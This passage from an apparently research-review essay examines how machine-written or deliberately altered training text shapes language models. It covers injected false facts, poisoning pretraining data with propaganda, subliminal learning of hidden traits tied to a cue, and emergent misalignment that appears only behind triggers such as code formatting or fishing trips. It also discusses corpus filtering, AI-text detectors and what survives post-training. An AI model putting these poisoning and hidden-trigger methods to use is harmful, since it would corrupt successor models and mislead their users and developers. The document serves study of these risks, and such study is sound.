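*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test that varied only the number of documents per fact. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents per fact. Each fact always accounted for a fortieth of the documents, and every document about it was false. The "belief rate" for these facts rose from 8% with one document each to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. The shrinkage formula from the earlier section gives the same pattern, in which adding documents has a large effect at first and then very little.

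Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that a small share of the training text can have a large effect. They trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had reported that 183 people faced legal action of some kind and that 24 of them were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The trained model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

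A share of 1.76% thus led to the false claim in 42% of answers, while a share of 10% in the hockey-puck experiment led to wrong answers in less than 10% of cases. The likely reason is that Churina and colleagues included nine true statements about the same facts for each false one, while the bushfire model's added text seems to have contained little that contradicted the misleading posts. The comparison is rough because the models, claims and questions all differ. The bushfire model's original pretraining text also presumably included accurate news reports about the fires, so false claims made up a smaller share of its whole training text than of the added text.

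*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* compares pretrained models of different sizes. The learned preference for one of two entities, described earlier, came from a model with 65 million parameters. The researchers also trained larger models, up to 1.3 billion parameters, and enlarged the corpus in proportion, so at any fixed share, the largest model trained on 20 times as much altered text as the smallest. But the preference was roughly stable across sizes before post-training, especially at the higher shares. If the amount of altered text alone determined the effect, the preference should have grown.

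Souly and colleagues found almost the reverse, since their effect held steady when the count was fixed and the share fell. The two results are compatible if local density determines the effect, because that density stayed roughly constant in both experiments. It was close to 100% after the rare cue that Souly and colleagues used, and lower among passages about the two entities, which ordinary web pages also discuss. But neither experiment varied the density while holding the count fixed.

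### Clean examples that strengthened a hidden habit

Some experiments from November 2026 are a problem for all three accounts. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could learn nothing from a set of altered examples but learn a strong habit from the same examples mixed with clean ones. They call this *Homeopathic Learning*, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait of another copy of itself from text with no visible connection to that trait. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only responses that were plain lists of numbers, so no training answer contained a German word. After they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered everyday questions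 in German.

Next, they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Adding the clean lists reduced the altered share of the training set from 100% to 4.8%. The count of altered lists remained 5,000, and their density among prompts that mentioned Michael remained 100%. None of the three accounts, in its simplest form, predicts a rise from 0% to 72%. Longer training doesn't explain the rise, because training on the 5,000 altered lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%. Training on 100,000 altered lists and no clean ones gave at most 4%.

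The researchers also varied the fraction of lists that were altered, keeping the training set at 30,000 lists. The rate of German answers was 0% when the lists were all clean or all altered, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were altered. In a second set of runs, the rate was 36.7% when 30% were altered and peaked when 35% were altered, so the exact position and height of the peak are uncertain.

The effect was not confined to number lists:

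| Trait, measured with the cue present | Altered examples without clean ones | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misbehaving in open-ended questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The 19th-century trait came from 600 examples in which the model called birds by outdated names from an 1838 book. The clean examples used names from the same book that are still in use. A language model judged the answers. A hand check of 220 answers it had counted as 19th-century found a coherent persona in only about 56%, so the true rates are probably lower. For the digits, the researchers trained a small image classifier on pictures with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label. Every run took the same number of training steps, so longer training can't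 explain this result.

The clean examples had to resemble the altered ones. The model answered in German 33.6% of the time when all the clean examples were number lists, but 0% of the time when the researchers replaced all of them with general instructions and answers. When they replaced only half, the rate was 28.4% with answers that the model had written before fine-tuning and 10.4% with the instruction dataset's own answers. The requirement was less strict in the misbehaviour experiment, where one set of general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, slightly above the 6.7% without clean data.

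The number of altered lists also mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 altered lists had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18% of the time, and 1,500 produced them 70% of the time. The same fraction of altered lists could have an effect in a large training set but not in a small one.

### A regression model of contrast

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model, which predicts a trait by adding up the contributions of different features. Every altered example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the cue (Michael's name). Let *t* be the task's contribution and *u* the cue's. The model fits the altered examples as long as *t* + *u* is close to 1, so these examples don't determine how the trait is divided between the two.

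A penalty on large changes settles the division. It equals

*a* × *t*² + *c* × *u*²

The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because a network represents a whole task much more strongly than a single name and so needs less adjustment to change its response to the task. With altered examples alone, the solution that needs the least adjustment links nearly all of the trait to the task. An everyday question from Michael contains the cue but no number list, so the trait hardly appears.

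Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so attributing the trait to the task now makes the predictions for those examples worse. In the formula, *m* clean examples raise the first penalty from *a* to *a* + *qm*, where *q* measures how closely they resemble the altered ones, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same task. The cheapest solution then attributes more of the trait to the cue. With *n* altered examples, the fraction of the trait that appears when only the cue is present is

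1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

The table uses the constants that the researchers chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

| Altered examples | Clean examples | Resemblance (*q*) | Fraction of the trait after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

The formula reproduces the rise with similar clean data, the failure of unrelated data and the need for a minimum number of altered examples, but it doesn't fit other results. It predicts that altered examples alone can never teach the cue, yet another model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more altered lists without any clean ones. The formula also puts the peak at 50% altered examples if the clean examples fully match the altered ones. A peak at 30%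 implies that *q* is only about 0.2, which seems low for prompts that differed little except in the name. The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

If contrast works like this on the web, human-written pages on the same subject could either redirect the influence of machine text or weaken it. Suppose that most AI-generated mortgage guides share a layout that human-written guides never use. A successor trained on both would then learn to associate the machine habits with the layout instead of with mortgages. If the machine guides look like the human ones, the human guides lower the density of machine text in a context that the successor can't divide any further. The German experiment tested only the case with a distinguishing feature, because no clean list came with Michael's name.

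### Misbehaviour that remains behind a cue

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing benign examples into the training data stops the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that resemble the bad training examples.

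In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o misbehaved in less than 0.4% of answers and GPT-4.1 in less than 2.1%, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
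|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

All the code in the mixture came from the insecure dataset, so the density in that context was the same in both rows while the overall share rose 4.5-fold. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, as expected from the density argument. GPT-4.1's rate rose by 12 points, so the overall share or the count seems to have had some influence on that model. These rates are averages across questions. For some questions, misbehaviour was most common at an intermediate mixture, and repeated training runs confirmed the pattern.

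In another test, the bad and benign training examples were as similar as possible. All of them were recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and no other recipe did. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, although the recipes didn't mention fishing trips.

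A cue can confine bad behaviour even without the benign examples that supplied contrast in these mixtures. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice alone. Every prompt asked the model to put its answer between a start marker and an end marker. The models misbehaved 12% to 23% of the time when the test prompt included that request, and no more than 1% of the time when it didn't. Adding an equal proportion of good advice, with prompts that lacked the request, barely changed either figure.

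This conflicts with the idea that contrast is always necessary, and the kind of training data may explain why. Bad advice is visible in every training answer, so a model can learn it directly, while the number lists contained no German. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that training on risky financial advice made a model misbehave without any clean examples. In their runs with a low learning rate, which limits how much each training step changes the model, the model misbehaved 53% of the time with a cue and 11% without it. At a higher learning rate, the cue had no such effect. How well a cue confines a behaviour therefore depends on the training settings as well as the data.

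### Spread beyond the altered context

In these experiments, partly changing the context reduced misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. When Saxena reworded the request for markers, misbehaviour in one model fell from 21.8% to 11.2%, and with a vaguer wording it was 10.0%. A later model that learned habits from machine-written mortgage guides might likewise show them, less often, when someone asks about loans in general.

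Misbehavior without the cue also varied by subject. Models trained on risky financial advice misbehaved 6% to 16% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for dangerous sports recommendations and at most 1% for medical advice. Saxena suggests that bad financial advice is harder to isolate because ideas such as risk and investment occur throughout general knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but three subjects are too few to establish it.

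False claims carry over less fully between languages. Churina and colleagues trained models on false statements in English, then asked them the same questions in English and Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages. In English, the models increasingly gave the wrong answer from the training text, whereas in Russian more of their answers were ambiguous. A false claim that is common in English could therefore weaken a model's knowledge in another language without fully replacing it. The researchers tested only Russian, which has far more training text than Welsh or Greenlandic.

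A model can also repeat a false statement when asked about it directly, yet hardly use it elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. In direct comparisons, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 96% to 100% of the time. In a guessing game, a fixed program then chose a capital from eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions. The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

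Models also made errors in the game on facts they still answered correctly when asked directly. The smallest model, trained on half as many statements, switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games, and 26 of those involved facts that passed the direct test. Measuring only direct answers can therefore overestimate or underestimate how far a false statement has spread.

### Fine-tuning on deliberately altered text

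These experiments started from a trained language model, except those with the mathematics models, the image classifier and the models that learned to favour one entity. Fine-tuning sets are small and often contain a single kind of text, so they can easily lack similar clean examples. A pretraining corpus nearly always includes human writing that resembles its machine text. The jump from 0% to 72% may therefore not occur in pretraining, where the contrast would be present from the start. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They worked mainly with two small language models and usually trained only a small set of added weights.

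The altered text also followed a much more regular pattern than anything on the web. Michael's name appeared in every altered list and in no clean one, and all the fish recipes were harmful. AI-generated web pages have no such marker, people edit many of them, and they share most of their features with human-written pages. The experiments are good evidence that models can confine a habit to a context, but they probably exaggerate how sharply a later model would do so after training on ordinary AI-generated text.

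### A pretraining experiment to separate the three quantities

A pretraining experiment could use invented subjects, such as fictional towns or devices, so that the researchers would control every document about them. People would write some of the documents, and a language model would write the rest. As in the earlier example, a stock phrase would appear in 50% of the model's documents and 5% of the human ones. The corpus could have 100 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens, about the size of the smaller corpus Wei and colleagues used.

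| Condition | Machine documents on the subject | All documents on the subject | Local density | Corpus-wide share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 400 | 500 | 80% | 2% |
| Lower density | 400 | 4,000 | 10% | 2% |
| Higher count | 3,200 | 4,000 | 80% | 2% |
| Higher corpus-wide share | 400 | 500 | 80% | 20% |
| No machine text on the subject | 0 | 500 | 0% | 2% |

A researcher can't change the number of machine documents, the total number of documents on the subject or the density without changing at least one of the other two. Each pair of the first three conditions therefore matches on one of these quantities. The reference and lower-density conditions have the same number of machine documents, the reference and higher-count conditions have the same density, and the lower-density and higher-count conditions have the same total number of documents on the subject.

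The next table gives the predicted rate of the stock phrase in new text about each subject. The column for shared information uses the shrinkage formula with *k* = 2,000. The count account doesn't give an exact rate, so its column compares each condition with the reference.

| Condition | If local density decides | If corpus-wide share decides | If contexts share information | If the count decides |
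|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 41% | 6% | 13% | – |
| Lower density | 10% | 6% | 8% | Same |
| Higher count | 41% | 6% | 29% | Higher |
| Higher corpus-wide share | 41% | 14% | 19% | Same |
| No machine text on the subject | 5% | 6% | 6% | Lower |

The condition with a 20% share needs its own corpus, in which machine text with the same phrase replaces human text on other subjects. The other conditions can share one training run. With 50 invented subjects per condition, they would need 450,000 documents, less than 0.5% of the corpus. A third corpus, five times as large but with the same documents on the invented subjects, would test whether dilution weakens an effect when count and density stay fixed, as Wei and colleagues found for memorised text.

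To test contrast, the researchers could format the machine-written documents on half of the subjects in a layout that the human-written documents never use. If contrast works as the regression model suggests, the phrase should appear mainly after prompts with that layout. Before training, they should also decide what counts as a context, using Nakkiran and Bansal's test of whether a similar model can learn to tell the groups apart.

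The comparison also needs matched controls. Tian and Rizoiu found that training a model on false capitals lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by 4.4 points. But an identical run with the true capitals lowered the score by almost as much, so the false statements accounted for only about 0.3 points of the drop. A control corpus could replace the machine-written documents about each invented subject with human-written ones in the same positions.

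Running several experiments in one training run would reduce the cost. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten experiments at once while training models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. They changed 1.8% of the training text and reproduced the main results of five earlier studies. They also developed a way to check in advance whether experiments would interfere with each other, by briefly continuing to train an existing model with different combinations of them, and found negligible interactions. Wei and colleagues checked their inserted texts by training three extra models, each with only one type of text, and the results matched those of the combined run.

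No published pretraining experiment seems to vary density, count and corpus-wide share separately. Invented subjects would make the results of such an experiment easier to interpret, but real ones may behave less predictably. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact to the pretraining text generally helps a model learn it and removing them generally hinders it, with exceptions in both cases. Each condition would therefore need many subjects. A follow-up on real subjects would need even more, because a model can also learn about them from documents the researchers' search missed.

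## How data selection and post-training change the effect

Developers select and weight their training text, then post-train the base model. Perhaps neither the share of machine text across the web nor its density in particular topics matters much, because these steps let developers control what the finished assistant learns.

For selection, this depends on whether each step treats machine and human text differently. Suppose that a step keeps a fraction *a* of the machine text in a context and a fraction *b* of the human text. If the local density was *d* before the step, it is now

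*da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*)

A filter that discards 90% of both machine and human text leaves the density of machine text unchanged. One that keeps 15% of the machine text and 10% of the human text would raise the density from 20% to 27%. Small preferences compound, so three such filters in a row would raise it to 46%.

### Crawling and language identification

Some website owners ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

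If AI-generated sites are as open to crawlers as misinformation sites, crawling raises local density. If a topic had equal amounts of human and machine text, and every site that bars any AI crawler barred the one a developer uses, the crawler would collect 40% of the human text and 91% of the machine text, raising local density from 50% to 69%. The real effect is probably smaller, because many sites bar only some crawlers, and hobbyists and small businesses also write about most topics.

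Next, a program identifies each page's language, and the developer keeps the languages the model needs. This can change the share of AI-generated text in the whole corpus without changing its density within a language. Visokay and colleagues classed 35.9% of pages in the August 2026 crawl as English only and estimated that 32.8% of those contained AI-generated text. Another 25.0% of pages combined English with another language, and the estimate for those was 20.2%. Keeping only these two groups would raise the overall share from 23.6% to 27.6%, but the density among English mortgage guides would stay the same.

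Language identification also lets through machine translations in the right language. To test AI detectors on Kazakh, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) collected passages from before ChatGPT that a program had identified as Kazakh with at least 90% confidence. Ozaman, a native speaker, then checked a random sample of 52. Five read like machine translations, and another 12 were broken or cut off.

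### Quality filters

Many developers use a classifier to choose the best pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. The classifier learns to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, then scores every page by how closely it resembles the good documents, and the developer keeps the top fraction. Whoever picks the good documents therefore decides what counts as quality, and in some widely used filters many of those documents are machine-generated.

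The DCLM filter was trained on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and on popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). IBM's *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a filter whose 200,000 examples of good text included 190,000 textbooks, blog posts, stories and other documents written by a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the FineWeb corpus, the model Llama 3 scored 500,000 pages, and a classifier trained on those scores removed 92% of the text.

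A filter trained on machine text may have learned only to recognise clear explanations, so it won't necessarily rank machine text above human text. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the DCLM filter ranked every sample from two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, among the top 5% of documents. The filter therefore seems to score text highly for a question-and-answer format that chatbots also use, whoever wrote it.

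For a more direct comparison, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and had 35 language models write comments on the same videos. They then joined the comments into longer documents and applied standard filters. Documents made from human comments, or from the comments of several models each told to take a different angle, survived at the highest rates. The filters removed more of the text from a single model. A classifier gave all the groups similar scores for educational value.

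Results for comments are weak evidence of how a filter would treat articles, but Tripto and colleagues note that standard filters select structured, informative text over social discussion, and that model-written comments contain more such structure. If the 400 machine documents in the earlier niche were guides and the 100 human documents were forum posts, a filter that kept half of the guides and a tenth of the posts would leave 200 machine documents and 10 human ones, raising the density from 80% to 95%. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to run the same filter on human and AI-generated articles about the same subjects.

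Quality filters are also poor at finding errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* concludes that developers need to check whether a text is correct or where it came from, because filters based on surface quality don't separate defective text from sound text of the same kind. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* projects that unfiltered Common Crawl text would produce better models than text selected by the tested filters at very large scales, up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. If developers filtered less for that reason, the densities in the training text would be closer to those on the web.

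### Removing near-duplicates

To find near-duplicates, a program splits each document into short sequences of words. For each pair of documents, it divides the number of sequences they share by the number that occur in either. If the result is high enough, it removes one of the two. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) uses an efficient version of this method to remove templated articles from Wikipedias in South Slavic languages. Removing them lowers the density of automated text in editions that have many such articles.

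Literal matching works much less well on text from language models, because a model can explain how to boil an egg in many different wordings. *CuraWeb* (2026) points out that it misses such rewordings, and adds a second step that groups documents by meaning. Tripto and colleagues also removed duplicates by meaning, which may be one reason their pipeline discarded more text from a single model. Removing duplicates this way should lower density most where one owner has published thousands of similar articles.

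Whether developers remove duplicates within each crawl or across all of them also affects the resulting models. In *FineWeb* (2024), Hugging Face describes trying both on the corpus it built. The team first worked backwards from the newest crawl, removing every document that matched one in a later crawl. This removed more than 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens overall, but hardly improved the models. In a crawl from 2013, the 10% that remained was worse training text than the 90% they had removed. The team then removed duplicates only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

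Removing duplicates only within each crawl lowers the density of AI-generated text, because old pages have had more time to accumulate copies across crawls. Suppose a topic has 100 human-written pages that each appear in 40 crawls and 100 AI-generated pages that each appear in 5. If the developer removes duplicates only within crawls, the corpus contains 4,000 human-written copies and 500 AI-generated ones, for a density of 11%. If the developer removes them across all crawls, the density is 50%. The density is lower in the first case because the corpus repeats the same old pages, which adds no human knowledge of the topic.

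### Weighting and repetition

Developers then decide how often to sample each source and language. Suppose a small language has 1,000 Wikipedia articles, half of them machine text, and 4,000 other web pages, a fifth of them machine text. Machine text makes up 26% of these pages. If the developer trusts Wikipedia and includes each article five times, the share rises to 37%.

If the developer instead upweights the whole language by repeating every document in it ten times, the density remains 26%, but the model becomes more likely to learn that density. The language's share of the corpus grows almost tenfold, for example from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the model sees machine documents in that language 13,000 times instead of 1,300. If each repetition taught the model as much as a new document, the local rate's weight in the shrinkage formula with *k* = 2,000 would rise from 71% to 96%. Repetitions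 teach less, so the true change would be smaller.

Developers building corpora for particular languages also have reasons to filter lightly or to add machine text. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of this Japanese model collected Japanese text as broadly as possible and prioritized corpus size. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes generating synthetic pretraining text for Indian languages, which deliberately raises the local density of machine text. On one measure of religious bias, its textbook-style Hindi scored 1.14, compared with 1.43 for the web pages it was based on. Raising the density can therefore reduce an unwanted trait if developers control how the text is made.

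English corpora also contain AI-generated text that was added deliberately. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering out 90% of the data leaves too little for long training runs, and it adds pages that a language model has rephrased.

### AI-generated text in recent corpora

In 2024, Hugging Face looked for signs of ChatGPT-generated text in FineWeb. The team counted seven phrases that ChatGPT often used, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", in each crawl. The phrases' frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The team warned that people also use these phrases and that many ChatGPT texts contain none of them.

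They had started looking because small models trained on the most recent crawls did unusually well on tests. They concluded that AI-generated text did not seem to do drastic harm, but said this might not hold for much larger training runs. Other things also changed between crawls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI-generated text.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) repeated the check with four of the phrases on two filtered corpora, FineWeb-Edu and the non-synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, and also used an AI-text detector. Both measures were flat before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards, so quality filtering had not kept AI-generated text out. The average educational score in FineWeb barely changed over the years, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the increase. However, the filter had already removed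 low-scoring pages, which limited how far the average could fall.

One way to avoid AI-generated text is to use only older crawls, but this can make a model worse at predicting newer text. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on text from each year. Each model best predicted text from nearby years and did particularly badly on text written after its training year. For recent years, unfamiliarity with AI-generated text may explain part of this gap. But the pattern also appeared in a corpus that ends in 2022, so older crawls must lack other things as well.

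### Filtering with a detector

A developer could also delete every document that a detector flags. In the formula at the start of this section, *a* is then the fraction of machine text that the detector misses, and *b* is the fraction of human text that it does not flag. The table shows the result for contexts that start at a density of 20% or 80%.

| Detector and text | Machine text caught | Human text flagged | Density after filtering, from 20% | Density after filtering, from 80% |
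|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, English | 72% | 4.5% | 7% | 54% |
| Ozaman's detector, Kazakh from models in its training data | 85.2% | 0.9% | 4% | 37% |
| Ozaman's detector, Kazakh from Kazakh-built models | 61.3% | 0.9% | 9% | 61% |
| Fakespot, Kazakh | 35.2% | 25.5% | 18% | 78% |
| TMR, Kazakh | 52.2% | 81.4% | 39% | 91% |

Open Pangram does well at the lower density, but in the niche of 500 documents it would remove 288 of the 400 machine documents and still leave more machine documents than human ones. A detector with the same false-positive rate would have to catch 97% of the machine text to bring the density down to 10%, compared with 58% if the starting density were 20%.

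Filtering with even a perfect detector would leave only 100 documents in that niche. A gentler option, which *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) lists among proposed remedies, is to sample human-like text more often instead of deleting the rest. But reaching a density of 50% would require showing the model each human document four times as often as each machine-generated one.

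Errors are larger in small languages, as the last two rows show. Fakespot and TMR are freely available detectors trained on English. TMR flags human Kazakh more often than machine Kazakh, so filtering with it would raise the density of machine text. Ozaman also adjusted five such detectors to flag about 1% of human passages in a Kazakh calibration set, and none then caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. The detector that Ozaman built is far better, though its figures may be somewhat optimistic because Ozaman chose its settings while looking at the test results. A detector built for another language would need human text for calibration, and where density is high, such text is scarce and may include machine translations.

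The trade-off between false alarms and misses affects major languages too. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual comparison, reports that the accuracy scores of two detectors fell by 12.7% and 14.0% under a strict limit on false positives. Text from new models is even harder to detect, and He and Govindan's method missed every test site written by several of the latest ones. According to Visokay and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the non-English texts in one benchmark, about twice as many as Open Pangram. However, Pangram 4 costs far more to run.

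### What survives post-training

Post-training could weaken whatever a model learned from machine text in pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the July 2026 study of public comments that favour one of two companies, measured this directly. The researchers then trained each pretrained model on ordinary chat and safety dialogues, a step called instruction tuning. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model preferred the favoured company than a model of the same size that had not seen the comments. The headings give the comments' share of the pretraining tokens.

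| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | Tuned model, 0.001% | Tuned model, 0.01% | Tuned model, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

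When the share of comments was 0.1%, about 40% of the shift remained after tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the two largest. A larger proportion remained at the lowest share, with 60% in the smallest model and 21% in the largest. After tuning, a hundredfold difference in the share of comments no longer clearly changed the preference of the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

This is good evidence that post-training can make the composition of the pretraining text less important. But the largest of these models is far smaller than current assistants, and the remaining shifts are small enough for chance to matter, since the test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. The researchers tested the base models on text formatted like the comments but tested the tuned models in a chat format, so some of the preference might have survived outside the chat format,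 like the behaviors that other models showed only when given a cue.

Other evidence suggests that the effects of pretraining can last. In Tice and colleagues' experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, about 60% of the effect of documents depicting well-behaved AI survived post-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites 2025 work by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues showing that it is harder for post-training to remove behaviours learned in pretraining than the reverse.

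The two experiments may differ because of what post-training rewards. Safety training pushes a model towards good behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo what the model had learned from Tice and colleagues' documents. Those documents also made up a much larger share of the training text, and the model saw more of them in midtraining. Model size can't explain the difference by itself, because the larger model kept more of the effect.

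Theory also gives a reason to expect that pretraining matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training with rewards usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, so it mostly redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give. In the ideal case,

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward / *β*)

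where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward for a correct answer about eggs is high enough to multiply its odds by ten. If the base model gave the right answer 20% of the time, it would now do so 71% of the time. If local density had pushed the base rate down to 2%, the same reward would raise it only to 17%. And if the rewards don't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, as is likely for an obscure subject, the base rate stays as it was.

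Real post-training departs from this ideal because training on one subject also changes answers on others. The tuned models lost most of their preference between companies, even though the dialogues presumably contained little about those companies. By contrast, post-training teaches an assistant's writing style directly, as the rise of stock phrases in Šekrst's tests suggests.
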